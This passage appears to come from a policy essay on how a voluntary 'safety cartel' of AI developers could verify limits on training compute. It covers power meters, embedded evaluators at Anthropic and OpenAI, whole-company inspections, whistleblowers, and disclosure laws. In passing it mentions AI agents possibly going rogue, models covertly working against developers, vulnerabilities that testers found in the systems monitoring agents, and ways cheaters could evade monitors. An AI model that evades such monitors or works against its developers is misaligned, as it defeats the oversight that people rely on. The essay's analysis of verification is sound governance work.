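Monitors can lower the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.34 by repeating the declared work on their own chips and measuring the energy it takes, but only if they know how fast the site's chips were running. No method in use today can establish that speed, and without it the ceiling stays near 1. Under the strictest assumptions, including limits on what kind of work a cheater would hide, the ceiling falls to 0.059.

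At a large site, hidden work can add up even if it uses a small fraction of capacity. If the A100 figures applied to 100,000 H100s, hidden work using 41% of capacity would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days, while work using 5.9% would take about 200 days. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers measured single chips with the chips' own energy counters and did not extend the formula to a whole site.

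### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose monitors check 10,000 workloads, of which 10 are hidden training runs, with a test that detects 95% of training runs and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The test would catch 9 or 10 of the hidden runs but also flag about 100 other workloads, so fewer than one in ten alarms would be real.

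A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Applied only to the 110 flagged workloads, a test with the same error rates would leave about 10, of which 9 are real. The chance of missing a cheater rises slightly, because a hidden run is caught only if both tests flag it.

But errors are often not independent. An innocent workload whose power use happens to follow the same pattern as training will look suspicious every time. If 20 of the 100 innocent workloads were like this, about 30 alarms would remain after the second test, and only 9 would be real. Monitors would do better to follow a power reading with a different kind of evidence, such as cloud records or the chips' own counters, than to repeat the reading.

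Continuous monitoring creates another trap. A meter that judges every five minutes makes 288 judgements a day. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest site would have a 94% chance of at least one every day. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by adding up the evidence over time. They compare each five-minute score with scores from innocent sites and find the share p of innocent scores that are at least as high. The running total starts at 1, and each score multiplies it by:

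**1 / (2√p)**

A score that only 1% of innocent periods reach multiplies the total by 5, while a typical innocent score multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which takes five such 1% scores in a row. In theory, this keeps the chance of accusing an innocent site below 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 innocent sites set off an alarm in a day, which is consistent with that limit.

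With 10,000 sites, 10 of them hiding training by the strongest method, a day of such monitoring would catch about 9 and falsely flag about 10 others. Inspectors could look into 19 alarms far more easily than 110. They could begin with simple checks, such as asking the company for its job logs, and visit only the sites where the company could not explain the alarm. If members punished a firm only after an inspection had confirmed the breach, few false alarms would lead to a penalty, and the agreement would avoid most of the damage that false alarms cause in Green and Porter's model.

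### What monitors could use now

These methods differ widely in how soon monitors could use them and in whose help they would need:

| Method | State of readiness | New hardware | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from chip sales | In use, with large gaps | None | Nobody |
| Satellite images | In use for large sites | None | Nobody |
| Electricity records | Usable as supporting evidence | None | Utilities |
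| Cloud records | Usable for chip-hours | None | Cloud providers, and probably their customers |
| Register of new chips | Feasible, because few factories make them | None for a paper register | Manufacturers and buyers |
| Power meter on a site | Tested only in simulation | A sealed meter | The site's owner |
| Readings from chips | Tested on up to eight chips | Tamper-resistant chips or add-ons | The owner and the chip maker |
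| Repeating declared work | Needs more research | Computers that both sides trust | The developer |

Chips could also report their own location, which would keep a register up to date. Scher and Thiergart consider the basic technique fairly simple but warn that current chips are probably not secure enough to stop owners from faking the location.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the wider set of options, including devices that intercept data passing between chips. It concluded that a determined government could probably get round both built-in chip features and external devices until researchers had made substantial progress. A company would have fewer resources for cheating than a government, so some of these tools might be good enough for a safety cartel sooner. Baker and colleagues thought methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower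 protection, were closest to being ready.

A safety cartel may not need near-perfect detection. In the earlier numerical example, an 11% chance of catching a breach each quarter was enough to deter it. If the results for meters and chip readings held up at real sites, either method's chance of detecting large training runs would be far higher than that wherever monitors had installed it. Cheaters would then have a strong reason to train elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the compute needed for a breach falls.

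Members could reduce this risk by declaring every site they own or rent when they join. An undeclared site would then be a breach in itself, and monitors would not have to prove that any training had taken place there. The same approach would help with consent. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in its own right, as a presumption of guilt does in nuclear inspections. A member could still turn the monitors away, but its rivals would know within days.

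## Evaluators inside the companies, and what rivals should learn from them

A power meter can show that a site is training a model, but somebody has to read the job logs and question the staff to learn whether the agreement allowed it. Embedded evaluators could do that. Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted outside assessors in 2026, though only to study the safety of each company's own models, not to check whether rivals were keeping their promises to each other.

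### What Anthropic promised and what it has allowed

In his September essay, Amodei called for evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods produce the behaviour it intends. He described this as the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

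Anthropic first announced a commercial evaluator, choosing the consultancy Accenture on 18 September to test its models and safeguards (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). By 15 October it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The team's six members work on company equipment in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026)), but it can redact the evidence for them.

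Anthropic used that right heavily in METR's first large study from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The near-doubling in the pace of improvement mentioned earlier comes from this study. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

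The access still revealed information that outsiders would not have learned. In August, Anthropic stated in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

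METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had reached no conclusion by then, so the cancellation is not a sign that anything was wrong. It matters for a safety cartel because monitors would need the same information to enforce Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute, and a member able to cancel the check could breach the cap.

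### What OpenAI and others have done

Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than the promise:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
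| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Rivals worried about internal deployment would therefore learn nothing about it from Transluce's public report.

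Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with an employee it has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

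Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, and the pilot falls even further short of what a safety cartel would need, because none of the four assessors is there to measure how much compute OpenAI uses or how fast it is advancing.

Google and Meta have let METR in on a smaller scale. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a one-month pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might go rogue. The signatories of the White House accord have also promised to work with outside auditors.

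### Inspecting the whole company

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) describes a much more demanding scheme, called Whole-Lab Inspection, for an agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change them. They could also walk through offices and data centres and question employees.

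AI Frontiers argues that such inspectors could verify even detailed limits without new technology, because companies already log the jobs on their chips and often record employees' screens and keystrokes. To enforce a limit on AI that improves AI, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were capabilities research. AI agents would search the rest of the records for signs of a breach.

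Tamper-resistant chips may be years away, but a company could open its logs to inspectors within days. Inspectors can also learn from the logs what the training was for, which they cannot learn from a power meter. But they can rely on the logs only if the company has not altered them or kept work out of them.

The existing systems have weaknesses even when nobody at the company is trying to deceive anyone. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which testers found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Managers who wanted to hide a project would have more control over the records than those testers did. Inspectors would also be unwise to let the company's own AI agents search its records for them.

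Even at a large company, a handful of inspectors could find a training run that occupies 100,000 chips for a month, because it would stand out in any accurate list of jobs. They would have far more trouble with research spread over thousands of small experiments. METR's study of Anthropic dealt with essentially one question at one company, and it took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

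Secrecy is a bigger problem between companies than between states. AI Frontiers argues that a country would give up few secrets by admitting inspectors, because its rival can already steal much of what the country's AI companies know. A company's competitors cannot lawfully hack it, so it has more secrets to lose by letting them in. The members of a safety cartel would therefore need neutral inspectors, much as the chemical cartels used AC-Treuhand.

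A neutral body that knew several developers' secrets would be a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Inspectors also cannot search a building they do not know about. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Satellite images and electricity data have the gaps described earlier, and sales records do not show where a chip went after its first buyer resold it. Inspectors at the declared offices could still notice indirect signs of a hidden site, such as senior researchers who no longer appear in any project, payments to an unfamiliar landlord, or a new model that does not match any known training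 run.

### Who the evaluators depend on

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the autumn study, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

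The main worry with METR is that it depends on the companies for access, which it cannot get elsewhere. METR has noted that criticising redactions might affect whether companies let it in again. Money is a smaller concern. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

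Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic wants evaluators that do not depend on it financially, yet the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about Goodfire, whose role at OpenAI looks to him like contract work.

None of this makes the evaluators dishonest, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic counts in its favour. But an evaluator that is free to criticise its host can still lose access to the evidence. The members of a safety cartel could fix this with a contract under which they fund the inspectors jointly, no member can dismiss them alone, and blocking a check is itself a breach.

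### What bank supervisors can do that evaluators cannot

Amodei points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic's evaluators resemble those supervisors mainly in working alongside staff. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books, the bank cannot remove them, and an employee who lies to them may be committing a crime. Anthropic's evaluators have only the access that the company grants.

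Supervisors with those powers still miss things. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, more than ten times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. The bank still lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives. A US Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of standard reports to the regulator.

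Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not pushed hard enough for repairs. Evaluators who could only publish a report would have even less leverage.

The confidentiality of American bank supervision would suit a safety cartel well. The authority that can punish a bank has the details behind its examiners' rating, while competitors and other outsiders know only that the bank is being supervised.

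### Employees who report a breach

Insiders can reveal what a company hides from its inspectors. The lysine cartel monitored its members with scorecards, but Mark Whitacre, an executive at Archer Daniels Midland, brought it down by secretly recording its meetings for the FBI.

Whistleblowers are especially useful for exposing hidden sites, since somebody has to order the chips, run the cooling and start the job. The earlier example gave a 63% chance of a leak if 100 people knew, but the chance falls to 18% if only 20 do. AI agents could make small teams practical by doing work that used to need dozens of engineers, so whistleblowers may become a less reliable source just as the temptation to cheat grows.

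The law only partly protects whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. A breach of a private agreement between companies might be neither, especially if the forbidden run was not dangerous. Members could promise not to retaliate against employees who report such breaches, release them from confidentiality when they speak to the monitor, and perhaps pay for information that proves correct.

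They would also need a private channel, which OpenAI's pilot does not offer. An employee who approaches Apollo's team without prior approval cannot have a substantive conversation until the assessors have told the company. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

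### When less transparency helps a cartel

Telling members everything the monitors learn about their rivals can backfire, even though secrecy makes cheating possible. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed this in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018).

Sugaya and Wolitzky were puzzled by cartels that worked to keep their members' figures private. In one graphite cartel, members passed a calculator around the table and each added its own sales, so that they saw only the total. Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation is that information about rivals helps a firm choose the best moment to cheat.

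In the earlier numerical example, a firm that cheats and is caught after one quarter loses future profits worth 54 today. Suppose the gain from cheating is 20 in nine quarters out of ten, but 80 in the tenth, when a rival is in trouble and a secret run would put the cheater decisively ahead. A firm that cannot tell these quarters apart expects to gain 26 from cheating, which is less than 54, so it complies. If the monitor's reports reveal the rival's trouble, the firm waits for that quarter and cheats, because 80 is more than 54.

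The result depends on how the cartel divides the market. Each firm in the model has a home market that the others have agreed to leave alone, and it notices when a rival invades. The cartel can therefore keep other information private with little loss in its ability to detect cheating. AI developers have no such territory, and on their own they would not notice a rival's hidden training run. They need someone to look for breaches, so the result is an argument against telling members about one another's progress, not against monitoring.

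### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a related conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a model in which the teams have no agreement. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

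A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to a rival.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, win, and get about s − Δ. It prefers to cut whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only:

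**s = the smaller of Δ/e and 1**

When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2 and leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that information can raise the danger, whether it is about a team's own capability or its rivals'. For a safety cartel the distinction matters, because developers already test their own models and the open question is whether they should also see the results of others. Solving the model for two teams, with e at 0.5 and each capability drawn evenly between 0 and a maximum, gives these chances of disaster:

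| Maximum capability | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's strength can make a race either more or less dangerous. In the upper row, capabilities vary a lot compared with what a team can gain by neglecting safety. A strong team that knows only its own strength expects to win and stays careful unless it learns that a rival is close behind. In the lower row, every team expects a tight contest, and publication reassures leaders who are further ahead than they feared.

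The model also assumes a single race with one outright winner and no later rounds in which to punish anyone. It fits a contest near its end better than a long rivalry, and it describes what members might do if their agreement broke down. A developer that had seen detailed reports on its rivals would then know exactly how close the race was.

### Three ways to report to the members

Both models locate the danger in what firms learn about one another's position. Neither suggests any harm in learning that a rival has kept its word. The members could therefore give the monitor far more information than they give one another, and choose among three rules for what it passes on:

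| What rivals receive | Trust | Trade secrets | Temptation to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict of compliant or not | Rests entirely on the monitor | Almost nothing leaks | Members cannot time a breach by their rivals' weakness |
| Aggregated figures | Members see the overall pace, but not who broke the rules | Fairly safe in a large group, not in a small one | A cheater can hide in the total |
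| Full data | Members can check for themselves | Plans and methods leak | Breaches are easier to spot, but so is the best moment for one |

Aggregated figures worked for the cartonboard producers, but a safety cartel would have few members. If there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. In a larger group, members couldn't work out any other member's figure from the total, including a cheater's. In the earlier example of a monitor, the estimate for each developer had a standard deviation of 10, and a cheater's average was 20 higher than a compliant developer's. If the estimates for five developers are added together and their errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 22, so the 20 that a single cheater adds is smaller than a typical error.

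Sharing the full data would let members catch a careless or captured monitor, but it would also give every developer its rivals' best ideas. Anthropic gave this danger as its reason for redacting METR's evidence, and it is a good reason, whatever other motives the company had. An agreement meant to slow development would defeat its purpose if its reports helped the slower members catch up. Sharing the full data is also the option most likely to cause trouble under antitrust law.

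Telling rivals only the verdict avoids most of these problems and appears workable, since METR was able to publish its overall conclusions while Anthropic withheld the evidence. METR did so a week after its staff finished work at the company, so reporting need not add much to the detection lag. But rivals would have to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence. They could ask a second body to repeat a sample of the monitor's checks, with access to the full evidence but no permission to share it.

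The monitor should have a third verdict, "could not verify", because a plain yes or no would also mislead when the monitor had been unable to check. It should come with a list of the checks that the member refused or cut short, following the better pattern of METR's reports, which identify what the company withheld. Anthropic's compute split would have received that verdict in October, and its rivals would have known what to ask for next.

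## What releases and public disclosures reveal, and what they leave out

Developers that refused to admit monitors would still learn something about one another from the models they all sell, the technical reports they publish, and the documents some laws require them to file about their largest models. Rivals can collect this evidence easily, but most of it concerns models that customers can already use.

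### What a release tells rivals

A member of a safety cartel would struggle to hide a breach of a release delay, because rivals can pay for access to a new model and test it within hours. The members would therefore need a monitor only to settle disputes over previews and minor updates.

A release is much weaker evidence about training. Suppose the members agree on a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one of them releases a model as good as its rivals would have expected from 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer may have used four times the allowed compute, but it may instead have found methods that need only a quarter as much compute, or trained the model on the answers of a stronger one. It could also have used twice the cap with methods twice as good. Testing the finished model would not show which of these happened, and a rule that punished surprisingly good models would do the most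 harm to the member with the best researchers.

An unremarkable release is weak evidence that a developer kept to the cap. A developer that broke the cap could keep the resulting model for its own staff and sell a smaller one distilled from it.

A gap between releases is also hard to interpret. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by subjecting them to export controls. Officials then worked with the company on security before it could offer the models. Rivals would have seen the same gap if Anthropic had been keeping a promise to wait or had fallen behind schedule.

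### How long models stay inside the company

Developers rarely announce when they finish training a model, so outsiders have few figures for the time between training and release. OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, but that was several model generations ago.

A more recent case gives only a minimum estimate of how long a company ran an unreleased model. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, OpenAI researchers have traced the Hugging Face breach back to early May 2026, when agents were evaluating an unreleased model. On 6 August, Nolan still described a model involved in the breach as secret and unreleased. If it was the same model, OpenAI had been running it for at least three months without outsiders being able to test it.

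Suppose a forbidden run takes three months and the developer then keeps the model internal for three more. Rivals would see the result two quarters after the cheating began. In the base example from the theory of cartels, the agreement survives a lag of up to six quarters, so they would find out soon enough. But if the cheater's lead meant that punishment could cut its profit only to 8 instead of 4, the longest tolerable lag would be two quarters, and they would find out only just in time. The cheater also chooses the release date, so it can lengthen the lag.

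### Estimating compute from the outside

When developers do not disclose their training compute, researchers try to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods behind the institute's database of AI models. If a developer has published the sizes of a model and its training data, analysts can use the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token. Otherwise, they look for details of the training hardware.

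A single published sentence can be enough. OpenAI once wrote that it had trained an image model called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

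At a utilisation of 50%, the top of the usual range, the answer would be 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

When even the hardware is unknown, analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. They use models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, then read off the compute that matches the model's scores. Epoch AI used this approach to look for Chinese models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It began with models that scored higher on two Chinese leaderboards than models known to have used slightly fewer than 10<sup>25</sup>.

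Estimating training compute from a model's benchmark scores cannot show whether a strong release came from more compute or more efficient methods, because the estimate assumes that the developer's methods are about as efficient as everyone else's. If a developer had found a way to train with half the compute, the estimate would be twice what the developer used. Epoch AI warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the scores went into the estimates. An accusation of cheating based on these estimates would be circular for the same reason.

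Epoch AI rates its confidence in each entry in its database, and each rating corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

These margins are wide for policing a cap. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the members set the bar for an accusation so that they would wrongly accuse a developer exactly at the cap only 5% of the time. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the ratings lead to these results:

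| Rating | Estimate needed for an accusation | Chance of catching a developer at twice the cap | Chance of catching a developer at five times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 27% | 78% |
| Likely | 10<sup>27</sup> | 13% | 31% |
| Speculative | 3.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9% | 19% |

In the earlier example, a false alarm rate of 5% meant that members needed a 21% chance of catching a breach each quarter. Only a Confident estimate reaches that level against a developer that doubles the cap, and Epoch AI mostly gives this rating to models whose developers have published the relevant details. A developer that planned to cheat could publish less to get a less certain rating. To prevent this, the members could require one another to publish enough for a Confident estimate and treat failure to do so as a breach.

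The number of models would not be a serious obstacle to monitoring. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 81 models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. Only about 15 would use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run at the time. A small team could study each of those closely if it had the data. But the forecast extrapolates from a database of known models, and nobody can count the ones that companies have never mentioned.

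### What companies choose to disclose

The most systematic survey of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 items of information about their flagship models. In the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, assessed 13 companies and the models they were offering in about May 2025. Information about computing and training data was especially scarce:

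| Subject | Average score | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (9 items) | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data (5 items) | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Release process (8 items) | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% |

OpenAI scored zero on compute even though it took part in the survey and submitted its own report. Only IBM and Writer, which sell AI mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute, so the Index is least informative about the companies whose training would matter most to a safety cartel.

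The average score across all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This drop overstates the decline in openness because the researchers made the test harder and kept only nine items unchanged. Some companies did stop disclosing certain information, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training compute of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

Even a figure for the final training run would leave out much of the cost of developing a model. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final pretraining run. It spent another $2 million each on searching for good training settings and on the later stages of training, and $4 million on preparing data. IBM's model is small and the proportions at frontier developers may be very different, but there are no published accounts that outsiders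 could use to check.

Openly released models are easier to assess. Anyone who downloads one can count its parameters, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta also disclosed how much data they had trained on. Outsiders can estimate the training compute from those two numbers. Seven of the 13 companies named any models from which they had derived their own. Rivals would need that information to detect distillation from a forbidden teacher model.

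The Index contains little about internal deployment. The closest item covers whether a company describes the stages of a release, which can include use by its own staff. Seven companies did so. Google, for example, wrote that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers and then to a small share of users. This describes a general practice and gives no dates for any particular model. A model that only employees can use would not receive a score, because the Index assesses released flagships.

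Anthropic and OpenAI received the same score on 85 of the 100 items, and Amazon and Google on 82. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest instead that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. Rivals can evidently reach similar levels of secrecy without agreeing on them, which is another reason not to infer an agreement from similar conduct.

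### What the law makes them disclose

Three laws now require some disclosure from frontier developers. The EU's AI Act comes closest to what a compute cap would need, because the amount of training compute triggers the duty to disclose. Under Articles 51 and 52, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes that threshold or after the developer learns that it will. Developers plan runs of this size well in advance, so the notice should often arrive before training ends.

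California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on releases and catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

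| Law | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or will | The European Commission | Within two weeks |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A report on a new model, including its risks | The public | By the day of release |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A state agency, in confidence | Usually every three months |
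| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | A state agency | Within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A state agency | Within 72 hours |

The notices that AI firms send the Commission would be useful to a safety cartel, but the cartel's members do not receive them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with similar disclosures under the EU Act, which go directly to regulators. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it can protect trade secrets. Rivals would learn little from seeing a model on that list, because the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is only a tenth of the cap in the example and almost every frontier model would exceed it. The 100,000 H100s described earlier would pass it in about three days.

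Wan and colleagues note that the Act also binds only companies that make their models available in the EU. A model that a developer never meant to offer there, or kept only for its own staff, could fall outside the rule.

Public reports under the New York law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, can omit much of what monitors would need. A report must give the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to disclose training compute or the date training ended. Adding that date to the report would be enough to show how long the company had the model before releasing it.

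Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from these reports. If they do, they must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, so rivals would at least know that something was missing.

The New York law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. In this respect it is better drafted than many proposals for a compute cap, because it closes the loophole of splitting one run into several. The members of a safety cartel could adopt the definition as it stands.

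Cartel members could also use the safety frameworks that both states require large developers to publish. In New York, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. If each member wrote the agreed restraint into its own framework, none could drop it without telling the others. The law also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks, so a member that cheated in secret would risk legal action as well as its rivals' anger.

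The confidential summaries come closest to covering internal deployment, but they would be of limited use in enforcing a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Both laws call for a summary of any risk assessment the company has made, but neither requires the company to list its unreleased models or record when staff began to use them. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could also begin and end between two summaries under the usual schedule. Rivals would not see the summaries anyway, since Plural, a legislative tracking service, notes that California exempts them from public records requests, and New York does the same.

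Incident reports arrive sooner, but under New York's definition they would not cover a forbidden training run that went smoothly. New York defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. California will publish only anonymised and combined information about incidents, once a year from January 2027, according to analysts at the state legislature.

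Members could make these laws more useful for monitoring by agreeing to send the monitor copies of everything they file. The documents already exist, and because lying in them carries legal risks, they would probably be more reliable than reports written only for the cartel.

### The federal framework that nobody can read

The US government has its own framework for examining models before release but has not made its contents public. President Trump ordered officials on 2 June 2026 to write the framework within 60 days, and an official said in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

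Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting on 4 August. Nolan reported that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can hand over such a model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials reportedly want a version as close as possible to the one going on sale. Open models would be exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

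This review comes late for a safety cartel, because by the time a model is nearly ready to launch, the developer has finished most of the training and may have used the model for months. A developer that did not intend to release a model would have no reason to submit it. The process is also voluntary, and Forlini notes that the order rules out treating it as a mandatory licence.

One reported term does apply to internal use. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the company's own employees would have limited access. If the reports are right, the framework includes a short version of the waiting period that Amodei later proposed. However, Nolan says only that the reports seem to suggest this restriction, and it would apply only to a model on its way to release.

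Secrecy also makes the framework a poor basis for an agreement. Members could not refer to its definitions unless they were sure they all had the same text, and outsiders could not check whether the government or the cartel had delayed a release. The proposed FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian agency, but Congress has not passed it.

### Internal deployment

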